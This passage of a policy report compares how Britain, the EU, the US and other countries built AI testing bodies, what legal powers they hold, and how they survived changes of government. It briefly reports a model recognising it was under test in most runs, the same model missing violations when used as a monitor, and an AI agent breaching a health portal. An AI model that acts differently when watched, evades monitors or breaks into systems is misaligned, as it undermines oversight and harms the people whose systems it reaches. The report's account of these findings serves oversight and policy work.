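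It is also unclear whether the institute regained full access. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, but named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan credited several weeks of talks with the developers and the American government for the access, including talks at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York. Senior politicians could therefore help the institute regain access, much as Rishi Sunak's involvement had helped it get access in 2023. An institute backed by a less influential government might have waited longer.

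A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. A broader duty would have forced Anthropic to choose between a British law and a request from its own government. The Commons committee notes that American and Chinese companies, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Where a company is based can therefore affect a government's power over it as much as the system of government does.

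### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act gives the EU more leverage, at least over companies that want to sell in its market. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

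To check whether a developer complies, the Commission would normally begin by requesting documents. It can fine a developer that refuses or gives false answers. If the documents are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also warn the Commission about a model that it ought to investigate.

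If the evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. The Commission can also restrict sales of a model in the EU or have the developer withdraw it. It can fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

Suppose a developer has an annual turnover of €30 billion, so the maximum fine is €900 million. Proper safety tests would delay a new model by two weeks, costing €20 million a day, or €280 million in total. A developer that cared only about money would skip the tests unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was at least 31 percent. If it expected a fine half that size, the chance would have to be at least 62 percent. The developer may therefore worry more about losing all its European sales of the model than about the fine.

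The Commission does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the act. How the act applies to models still under development is less clear, because it excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. If an agent broke into a hospital's computers during a test that its developer believed was sealed off, lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion covered the test.

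By the start of December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or market restriction under its new powers. Four months is too short to judge the law by its penalties, since an evaluation takes time and the company has a right to respond. A developer may also cooperate with a request for information to avoid a fine or restriction. But the Commission's small evaluation team can examine only a limited number of models in depth, and a developer that doesn't expect to be examined has less to fear from these powers.

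### American agreements and older laws

The American centre relies on voluntary agreements, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. These agreements give it access to models and let its staff work with the companies on testing methods, but developers can legally ignore its advice.

The Biden administration could compel developers to report information under its 2023 executive order. That power lost its basis when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

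The Trump administration has since influenced developers without a new statute. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (CNBC, July 2026) reported that officials were deciding which organisations could use the latest models, a choice the companies had previously made. They had also asked OpenAI to limit access to one of its releases. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. According to Stan, Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic earlier that year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

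Companies have reasons to accept such requests even when they doubt the government could enforce them. The federal government is an important customer, and export-control law gives it some power over the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. This influence can work faster than legislation, but it makes the rules hard for outsiders to know. On 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A task force's announcement cannot create a legal duty, so the requirement is binding only if an existing law supports it.

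The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, has clearer powers under much older law. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission Act has banned unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A developer could break the ban on deception by advertising safety tests it had never run, or the ban on unfair practices by selling an agent it knew would delete customers' files.

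The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and testimony during an investigation, and a court can enforce the demand. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 it used its power to conduct such studies to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about their investments and partnerships. If the FTC finds a violation, it can order the company to stop, or it can negotiate a settlement that it then supervises, often for 20 years.

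These powers are a poor substitute for an AI law. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order. It cannot require a developer to submit a model for testing before release. The law is about harm to consumers, so it is better suited to a misleading advertisement than to a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. The law does make it riskier for companies to break public promises, but a cautious company might respond by promising less.

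American states can also legislate while Congress is deadlocked. California passed a law in September 2025 that required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state from January 2026. Federalism adds veto players in Washington, but it also gave supporters of regulation a second place to seek legislation. However, states have no intelligence agencies and much less expertise in weapons than the federal government, and Congress can override their laws.

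| Body | Can demand information | Can test without consent | Can stop a release | Can fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | No | No |
| European Commission | Yes | Yes, most clearly once the model is on the EU market | No advance approval, but it can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| US AI centre | No | No | No | No |
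| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes, for investigations and studies | No general testing power | Only as a remedy for breaking the law | Mainly for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule |

### The case for starting without powers

A body can do useful work before it has powers over companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. If ministers had waited for the AI bill, Britain would still have no testers. This is a good reason to open a body without powers, but a weaker reason to leave it without them for three years. The EU AI Office recruited and prepared while the AI Act was taking effect, and a British government could have drafted a bill while its institute was hiring.

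Ministers can reply that they needed the institute's experience to write a sensible law. In 2023 much of the public debate was about chatbots that might give dangerous answers. By autumn 2026 ministers were also worried about agents that broke into computer systems on their own, and a law that listed the tests of 2023 might not have covered such agents. Parliament could avoid this problem by putting the power to demand tests in an act and leaving the choice of tests to regulations. But then it would be voting for a power before it knew how ministers would use it, which is much of Smith's complaint about the Cyber Bill clause.

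Developers may trust a tester more and tell it more if it cannot punish them. Their engineers can also explain a model's weaknesses in ways that formal documents do not. However, companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse to cooperate, so a voluntary scheme may work worst with the companies a government most needs to test. The Commons committee says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

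One solution is to give the power to a different body. Britain does something similar in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre helps companies that have suffered an attack, while the data protection regulator can fine them for poor security. The centre has said it will not pass a company's confidential information to that regulator without asking the company first. An AI institute could make the same promise about ordinary weaknesses, but it would need an exception for severe dangers, such as a model that might help someone start an epidemic. That exception would make developers warier.

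Another option is a reserve power to compel access, which ministers could use only against a developer that refused to grant it voluntarily. Most testing could remain voluntary, but companies would know that ministers could override a refusal. The power would work only if companies believed ministers would use it, and a government that wants a developer's investment, or fears a dispute with Washington, may never do so.

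Opponents of compulsory powers also warn that companies will delay products or keep them out of the country. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures are limited evidence against an AI law. Britain had no such law, so something else must explain its 7 percent, perhaps data protection rules or the order in which companies enter markets. At most, the AI Act might explain the four-point difference between Britain and the EU, and other European rules could account for some of it. Even so, a delay could matter a great deal if British companies needed the model to find weaknesses in their own software.

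A duty to report incidents would be a relatively easy place to start, because the government would not have to decide in advance which tests a model must pass. The duty would still need clear definitions. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said that success would depend on which organisations the duty covered and what counted as "frontier" AI or an "incident". Baker also pointed out that a company cannot report what it has not noticed. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal, the breach took months to come to light. A reporting law would therefore also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

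## Lasting through a change of government

Britain and the United States each announced an AI testing body in November 2023 without passing a law, and both have outlasted the leaders who founded them. The British institute has worked under three prime ministers and the American centre under two presidents. The British institute has far more technical staff than it had under Rishi Sunak, and in November 2026 its directors briefed the prime minister on the risks of advanced AI. By then, the American centre had changed its name twice, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

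### Five kinds of survival

An oversight body has a name, a legal form, a staff, a mission and some degree of independence. It can lose any of these and keep the others. Its legal form is the kind of body it is and the organisation it belongs to. Its mission is the work it does, which may differ from what its founding document lists. Its independence is the freedom to reach and publish findings that ministers or companies would dislike.

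An agency's work can survive even when the agency does not, as happened in the United States in 1995. A new Republican majority in Congress wanted to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) recounts that Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines along with most of its work. The National Biological Service also ceased to exist as a separate agency, but most of its staff and functions moved to the third target, the Geological Survey, which survived.

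| | Name | Legal form | Staff | Mission | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Changed in 2025 | Still a unit in a department, but a different one | Larger, though some early leaders have left | Narrower on paper, still covers loss of control | No legal protection, still publishes |
| US AI centre | Changed in 2025 and 2026 | Still part of NIST | Has lost staff and leaders | Still tests models, with more weight on national security and competition | No legal protection, has stopped publishing |
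| CISA | Unchanged | Statutory agency | Lost almost a third in 2025 | Less work on elections | Answers to the homeland security secretary |
| White House pandemic office | Unchanged | Statutory office | Almost none by mid-2025 | Largely dormant | Answers to the president |

If each of the five had an independent 80 percent chance of surviving a change of government, all five would survive only about a third of the time. In practice they tend to fail together, because a government that dislikes a body's mission also has a reason to remove its leaders. But even a fairly friendly new government is likely to change something.

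### How often governments close agencies

Political scientists long thought that government agencies almost never close. Their main evidence was Herbert Kaufman's 1976 study, which compared the American agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had closed.

Lewis points out that this method favours long-lived agencies. An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1960 would not appear in either year's list. All 27 closures came from the 175 of Kaufman's agencies that already existed in 1923, so the share that closed was about 15 percent, not 6. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than those outside.

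Lewis instead followed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's official manual, which lists closures. By the end of 1997, 251 of them, or 59 percent, had closed, although the article gives the share as 62 percent. The agencies had existed for a combined total of about 6,550 years, which implies that about 3.8 percent closed each year. If that risk were constant, an agency would have an 86 percent chance of lasting four years, 73 percent for eight years and 46 percent for twenty. But the real risk varies, and Daniel Carpenter found that it neither rises nor falls steadily with age.

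Politics was one of the main causes of closure. Lewis compared the party holding the House and the presidency each year with the party that held them when the agency began, and found that agencies were more likely to be closed once their opponents had gained power. Disagreement over policy can look like concern about efficiency. When investigators found outside influence over loans at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation in the early 1950s, both parties accepted there was a problem, but Democrats wanted to reorganise the agency and Republicans wanted to abolish it.

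Another of Lewis's cases, the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, more closely resembles an AI testing body because it was a research office. Its unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices had upset members of Congress, and a survey it ran in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives over race. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished it and gave its work to two other agencies. An institute that reports that a popular AI model is dangerous could make the same kind of enemies.

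Lewis counted an agency as closed only if it disappeared with all its functions, or changed its name, location and functions together. An agency that only changed its name or moved whole to another organisation counted as surviving. By that rule, both AI institutes have survived. Lewis's sample excludes research institutions, so its closure rate is only a rough guide to the institutes' risk of closure.

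### In Britain, new ministers matter more than new parties

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British public bodies between 1985 and 2008 and found that a change of party made no difference to a body's risk of closure. They measured the policy distance between each body's founding government and the government of the day. Their finding goes against Moe and Caldwell's account of Westminster systems, which implies that changes of party should endanger British agencies even more than American ones.

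Right-wing governments closed more bodies than left-wing ones, and governments of both kinds closed more when they were heavily in debt. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because a government that abolishes a regulator makes investors doubt its other promises. A government can therefore have a reason to keep a body even when no other institution could block the closure.

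The danger to agencies in Britain seems to come from individual ministers. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015) studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Meeting its performance targets did not protect an agency, and the replacements performed no better. Agencies that depended less on government funding were somewhat safer. Public Health England fits this pattern, since a Conservative health secretary closed it seven years after it opened under a Conservative-led government.

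O'Leary (2015) looked at the public bodies that the coalition government of David Cameron and Nick Clegg reviewed in 2010. Political turnover again had no significant effect on which bodies were listed for abolition or merger, but a body's type and age mattered. Advisory bodies were five times more likely to be listed than other types.

None of these British samples includes units inside departments. The AI institute is closer to an advisory body than to a regulator, because it gives ministers expert findings and has no powers over companies. It also attracts a lot of media attention and gets almost all its money from the government. On this evidence, it is the sort of body a new minister might well replace.

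Consensus systems have similar conflicts. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014, and argues that governments often reorganise agencies to undo the protections that their rivals built into them. Germany's cyber office, the BSI, has had a founding act since 1990 and has survived every change of government since, but the act gave its president much less protection. In October 2022 the interior minister removed the president, Arne Schönbohm, after a television programme criticised his contacts with a lobby group.

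### Does a statute lower the risk of closure?

A statute probably lowers the risk, though not by as much as the simple averages suggest. Howell and Lewis found that American agencies created by statute lasted longer on average than those created by executive or department order. Lewis gives two reasons to expect such a gap. Closing a statutory agency normally takes an act of Congress, and statutory agencies can more easily win support on the committees that oversee and fund them.

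However, Congress is more likely to legislate for a large programme with broad support, which would be hard to close anyway. The British evidence has the same weakness. Greasley and Hanretty found that non-ministerial departments and executive public bodies, which usually have a statute, lasted longer than other types. These bodies also tend to have more staff and spend more money, so closing them costs more. Greasley and Hanretty had no reliable data on staff or spending, so they could not separate the effect of size from the effect of having a statute.

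A British statute is also easier to undo than an American one. The Public Bodies Act 2011 listed many bodies that ministers could abolish, merge or alter by order, even when an earlier act of Parliament had set them up. According to the Hansard Society's *bonfire of the quangos legislation fizzles out* (2017), that power lasted until February 2017.

In the United States, a body can close while the law that created it remains in force. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give members expert advice on science and technology. In 1995 a new majority stopped funding the office, and it closed. Congress never repealed the founding act, so supporters have since campaigned for money to reopen the office, without success. A founding law would protect an AI body from a hostile president more than from a hostile Congress.

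### The British institute under Starmer and Burnham

Britain's AI Safety Institute was eight months old when Labour won the July 2024 election. Keir Starmer's government kept it and at first planned to give it legal powers. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. The government wanted it to concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

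The announcement came three days after an international summit in Paris where the American vice president, JD Vance, had played down AI safety and complained of excessive regulation. The new name may have been meant partly for the American government. It also let Labour ministers make a Conservative creation their own without closing it, and it cost much less than the kind of replacement that James and colleagues describe.

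The institute's mission changed less than its name. In the letter telling Parliament about the new name, Kyle wrote that the government had to consider dangers from AI models themselves as well as from criminals who misuse them. The institute's leadership also kept close ties to the prime minister's office. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) described Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as an AI adviser to Starmer. Henry de Zoete, who later became one of the institute's directors, had advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

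Andy Burnham succeeded Starmer in July 2026 without an election, and Labour remained in power. Yet within days Burnham had changed the institute's place in government more than Starmer had after defeating the Conservatives. The Cabinet Office announced in a fact sheet on 22 July that the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) would go to other departments. The institute would move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and the use of AI in public services. Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which would include an AI taskforce with its own prime ministerial adviser.

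The move brought the institute closer to the prime minister. The team that promotes the use of AI in government moved with it, so it still shares a department with the team that tests AI for dangers. The two can remain separate in practice, but the same senior officials and ministers have to weigh the testing team's warnings against the other team's plans.

The government did not state the cost of the reorganisation in the fact sheet. The Institute for Government's average of about £15 million for a new department or mid-sized merger gives a rough idea of the upfront cost, though Burnham split DSIT among several departments, which may have cost more. Most of the harm comes from lost time. A digital policy consultant told Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, that there was no point expecting any work to get done before September or October. Officials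 had to find out whom they worked for, move offices and get new email addresses.

DSIT had lasted less than three and a half years. A senior official said the business department created in 2016 took about two years to work properly as one organisation. If DSIT took as long, it had only about 17 months of normal operation. The same reorganisation put the government's security vetting service under a new agency. The AI institute's recruits need vetting, so any disruption to that service could delay hiring.

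Ball also reports concern that Burnham had scattered AI policy across departments. The business department took responsibility for emerging technologies and companies' adoption of AI, while the culture department took over the government's AI incubator, which builds tools for public services. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend cabinet, but it was unclear how much of this work Narayan would oversee. The institute moved intact, so it was disrupted less than teams that ministers split up. At the end of November, its website still described it as part of DSIT.

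### The directors' letter of 29 November

De Zoete and the institute's other director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026 about the risk that AI could escape human control. Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and the government published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain, but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

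They also warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and said there was no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Some of the evidence came from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, lists the main figures. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI reported that for every day each of its researchers worked, they directed almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents.

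The institute's own tests are further evidence that it kept specialist staff and access to recent models through two changes of prime minister, because it needed both to produce the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 percent of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When testers used the same model to monitor another one, it missed 19 percent of known violations, and 51 percent when it was also given the other model's written reasoning.

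The letter is also good evidence that the institute's original mission survived. Sunak founded the institute after leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him in Downing Street that AI was advancing quickly. Three years later, its directors were still warning his successors about loss of control, although the institute's name might suggest a narrower focus on espionage and crime. Burnham credited Sunak for the institute and called it "a global asset", which is unusual for a new leader given how often British ministers close their predecessors' agencies.

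The letter is weaker evidence of independence. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and its warnings supported a policy he was announcing that day. Burnham wanted an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the government, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministers had just bought for public services, would be a harder test. No law would oblige the prime minister to let the institute publish it.

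Burnham's plans make the institute harder to close. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked the institute to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries. If foreign governments come to rely on the institute's tests, a later prime minister who wants to close it will have to explain the decision to them as well as to Parliament. But like the institute's creation under Sunak, these plans depend on the prime minister's interest.

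### The American institute after Biden

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The US AI Safety Institute did not close, because it rested on duties that Congress had already given NIST by law, and Trump could not revoke those laws. But the institute lost the support of a White House that had made AI safety a priority.

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025. The Trump administration did not take the institute's staff to the Paris summit that month, and it soon began cutting recently hired federal workers. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick said people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation, and that the renamed centre would help American companies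 innovate.

The change of party altered the centre's mission, but much of the technical work, including testing, continued. CAISI was to be the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing and, like the old institute, to look for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign rules the administration considered a burden on American companies. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

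The centre's leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed them within days. A successor resigned in July. The head of NIST has since doubled as the centre's acting director, according to ABC News. It also reported in November that the centre had recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name uses Trump's preferred term for AI.

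The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Officials can still use an unpublished report to protect government systems, and the developer can use it to fix the problem. But outsiders can no longer check the centre's methods or find out whether a developer ignored its advice. They also cannot tell whether the centre is still doing much testing, so a halt in publication can hide a loss of staff or a change of mission.

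### The centre's place in the Commerce Department

The centre is a unit of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and it has no legal independence from either. NIST still advertises the centre's jobs. Press accounts can make the centre sound more separate than it is. ABC News, for example, calls it an independent division of the department, but also refers to its parent institute, which is NIST. Formally, the centre's acting director, who also heads NIST, reports to the commerce secretary, who reports to the president.

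In practice, the centre may now have a second chain of command. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. An informal arrangement needs no order and no vote in Congress. Formally moving the centre out of the Commerce Department would be harder, because Congress funds it through NIST and moves between departments usually need legislation.

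Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress the centre's findings to please AI companies. Others expect that closer contact with the president will bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The British institute's experience supports both views. It gained from direct access to Sunak, and Burnham has also moved it closer to Downing Street. However, Burnham announced the move and the institute still publishes, so outsiders can judge how its work is affected. They would find it much harder to judge an unannounced arrangement at a centre that no longer publishes.

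The centre has some powerful supporters. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. Companies may prefer one federal tester with technical staff to a variety of state rules, and a positive result from a government tester can reassure their customers. Their support may help to keep the centre open, but it would do less to protect the centre's independence if the centre had to publish something that damaged one of them.

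### Bills to write the centre into law

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to establish the institute in law. That July the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill that would have established the institute at NIST. In September the House Science Committee approved a separate bill, sponsored by the Republican Jay Obernolte, that would have set up a similar centre under a different name. Neither bill got a vote in its full chamber, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

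Supporters tried again in 2026. Senator Todd Young's office promoted a new Future of AI Innovation Act in February. In June the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's new bill, which would put CAISI into law and authorise funding for it until fiscal 2032.

The 2024 bills stalled at committee approval. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in the same form and go to the president. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must start again. The quickest route would be to attach the proposal to a large bill that Congress has to pass, as congressional leaders did for the White House pandemic office in 2022.

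A founding statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the centre by memo. It would do less to protect the centre's name, its director or the publication of its results. In September 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Defense to use "Department of War" as a second title without waiting for Congress, so even a name set by statute is not entirely safe. A director who serves at the pleasure of the secretary could still lose the job within days. And unless the law required the centre to publish its results, officials could keep them private.

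### A statute without staff: CISA and the pandemic office

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was established by a law that Trump signed in 2018. The AI centre's supporters want a similar law for the centre. In November 2020, Trump dismissed CISA's director, Chris Krebs, who had publicly defended the security of that month's election. The agency continued under Biden and grew.

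When Trump returned to office in January 2025, CISA had about 3,400 employees. By the end of the year it had about 2,400, mainly because many people accepted offers to resign or retire early. The agency also cut back its work with states on election security, and the Department of Homeland Security moved some of its staff to immigration enforcement. The Senate did not confirm a director during the year. Congress left CISA's name and legal duties unchanged.

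CISA has since tried to recover, and the roughly 250 recruits waiting for security clearance in September 2026 would replace about a quarter of the people it lost in 2025. But they would not immediately have the experience of those who left, or their contacts in the power companies and water utilities that CISA helps to protect. The agency may need years to train replacements for staff whom a president can cut in months.

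Biden's appointees left the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in January 2025, and the new administration let it stay almost empty. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's work on biosecurity, resigned that July. Congress had barred presidents from abolishing the office on their own, but it could not choose the director or make a president hire staff.

The office still existed legally, so a future president could appoint a director without asking Congress for a new law. That is easier than starting again, but it does not help while the office is empty. If a pandemic had begun in late 2025, the office would have had no one who knew how to coordinate the response. An AI testing body left empty would lose its value even faster, because its staff's knowledge of models and testing methods goes out of date within months.

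Britain's experience is almost the reverse. The UK Health Security Agency has no act of its own, yet it kept its main functions after Labour won the 2024 election. The health secretary has legal duties to protect public health, and ministers need somebody to carry them out. Whether a body lasts can depend less on having a statute than on whether the government would miss its work within weeks or only at the next crisis.

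### Protecting more than the name

A law could protect an AI body's work more directly by setting duties that outsiders can check. It could require the body to publish a summary of each test within a set time, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and require the director to tell the legislature how many specialists the body employs and which major models it has not tested. A government could still cut the body back, but it would have to do so in public or break the law.

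Canada's Public Health Agency shows the value and limits of such clauses. Its 2006 act gave the Chief Public Health Officer, who then ran the agency, a legal right to report to the public. In 2014 Stephen Harper's government, which by then had a majority, changed the act and put a separate president in charge. The chief officer kept that right but no longer managed the agency's staff or budget.

Funding from outside the annual budget would also help, if James and colleagues' finding about financial autonomy applies to AI bodies. The obvious source would be fees from developers. These would be safer if they were set by law and payable whatever the result, so that a developer could not withdraw them after a bad report. However, a British or American government would need legislation to impose such fees, so a body that most needs protection from its government would first have to win that government's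 support.

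## Comparing the timelines and what explains them

Britain, the United States and the EU each took only two or three months to start an AI oversight body after publicly promising one. They differed more in the time they took to build a technical team, and only the EU has since gained compulsory power over AI companies. The same governments took much longer to set up some of their pandemic and cyber agencies, so the system of government cannot be the only thing that determines speed.

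### Months to each milestone

The table counts calendar months from the public commitment, which is the first of the five milestones, to each of the other four. Because it ignores days, a figure can be off by up to a month. These are the dating rules:

- **In being:** the founding decision or act takes effect. If there was no such document, the date is the appointment of the first leader.
- **Funded:** the body has money of its own, or opens inside a host that can pay for it.
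- **Staffed:** there is evidence that its people are doing its main job. For an AI institute, that means testing models before release.
- **Compulsory power:** the power is in force, whether the body holds it directly or through its parent.

Bodies that took over an existing organisation or team are in a separate group. Renaming a body does not restart its timeline. A blank means the body had not reached the milestone by early December 2026.

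| | Committed | In being | Funded | Staffed | Compulsory power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New bodies** | | | | | |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 | 2 as a taskforce, 7 as an institute | 0 | 10 | |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | 3 | 3 | 11 | |
| HERA (EU, pandemics) | September 2020 | 12 | 12 | About 17 (planned) | 25, in emergencies only |
| **Built from existing teams** | | | | | |
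| EU AI Office | December 2023 | 2 | 2 | About 24 | 32 |
| UK Health Security Agency | August 2020 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 14, inherited |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | November 2015 | 11 | 11 | 11 | |
| CISA (US, cyber) | October 2015 | 37 | Already | Already | Already, for some chemical plants |

Some of these figures are less comparable than they look. The AI Office's staffing date is roughly when it reached its planned size of 140, because its first model test has no clear public date. HERA's staffing date is the Commission's own target. The EU's 32 months run from the political agreement on the AI Act, when the hardest bargaining was over. The power took 64 months if counted from the Commission's proposal in April 2021. HERA's power comes from the 2022 emergency regulation and applies only after the Council activates it.

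Taking over existing teams did not help bodies open sooner, but it usually gave them working staff sooner once they opened. The National Cyber Security Centre could do its job from the day it opened, and the UK Health Security Agency was fully running six months after it was established. The British and American AI institutes each began testing unreleased models about eight months after getting a leader. The AI Office is the exception, because most of the officials it took over were not the model testers it needed.

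Inherited powers also help explain the timelines. Diagnostic laboratories already had to report certain infections to Public Health England, and that duty carried over to its successor. No government had an older AI regulator whose powers a new institute could inherit.

### Seven other national institutes

Seven more countries have founded AI safety institutes or given an existing body the role. None waited for a new law before starting.

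| | Host | From commitment to opening | Budget | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | December 2023 to February 2024, 2 months | No clear figure | Government decision |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | May to November 2024, 6 months | No clear figure | Government decision, later an act |
| Canada | Federal industry department | April to November 2024, 7 months | C$50 million over five years | Government decision |
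| Australia | Federal industry department | November 2025 to April 2026 (planned), 5 months | A$29.8 million over four years | Government decision |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, at Nanyang Technological University | Existing centre, given the role in 2024 | S$50 million from 2022 | Existing research centre |
| France | Network of existing public bodies | Testing programme in May 2024, institute in January 2025 | No clear figure | No new legal entity |
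| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Consultation in October 2024, announcement in January 2025 | Small share of the mission's budget | Cabinet-approved programme |

Japan was the fastest. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced its AI Safety Institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024, according to the economy ministry's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024). Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology organisations take part (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The director, Akiko Murakami, has kept a senior job at an insurance company. The number of participants evidently did not delay the opening, but the institute stayed small. Almost two years later it had roughly 30 staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The prime minister has since spoken of expanding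 it to about 200, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*.

In May 2024, South Korean officials told The Asia Business Daily that they wanted to open an institute that year, but they had not yet chosen a host. They settled on ETRI, a government-funded research organisation, which supplied eight staff at the start. The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director* reported plans to expand to 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. The director said the institute was not a regulator.

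The OECD notes that South Korea's AI Basic Act then gave the institute a legal basis. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, as Choi, Ko and colleagues had said it would in their guide to Korean AI law. It lets the science ministry demand documents from AI businesses and inspect those it suspects of breaking the rules. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korea therefore had some power to compel AI businesses 20 months after committing to an institute, though the ministry holds that power and the penalties are far weaker than the EU's.

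Canada promised its institute in the April 2024 budget and opened it on 12 November. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes a small office in the industry department that directs research done elsewhere. Of the institute's C$50 million, C$27 million went to CIFAR, a research organisation that funds outside scientists. The National Research Council handles projects that the government chooses. This arrangement let Canada use its universities without hiring many people, but grants to professors do not produce a team that can test a new model within days. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised to expand the institute's own capacity to evaluate models.

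Australia signed the international declaration that led to a network of institutes in May 2024 but did not announce its own for another 18 months. According to briefing papers in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), the institute would be a branch of the department with four teams and no statutory powers. Officials expected that buying computer systems and hiring through normal civil service competitions would take several months and slow down over the summer holidays. They planned to have in-house testing by 30 April 2026. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget* that only about A$3.5 million was available in the first financial year.

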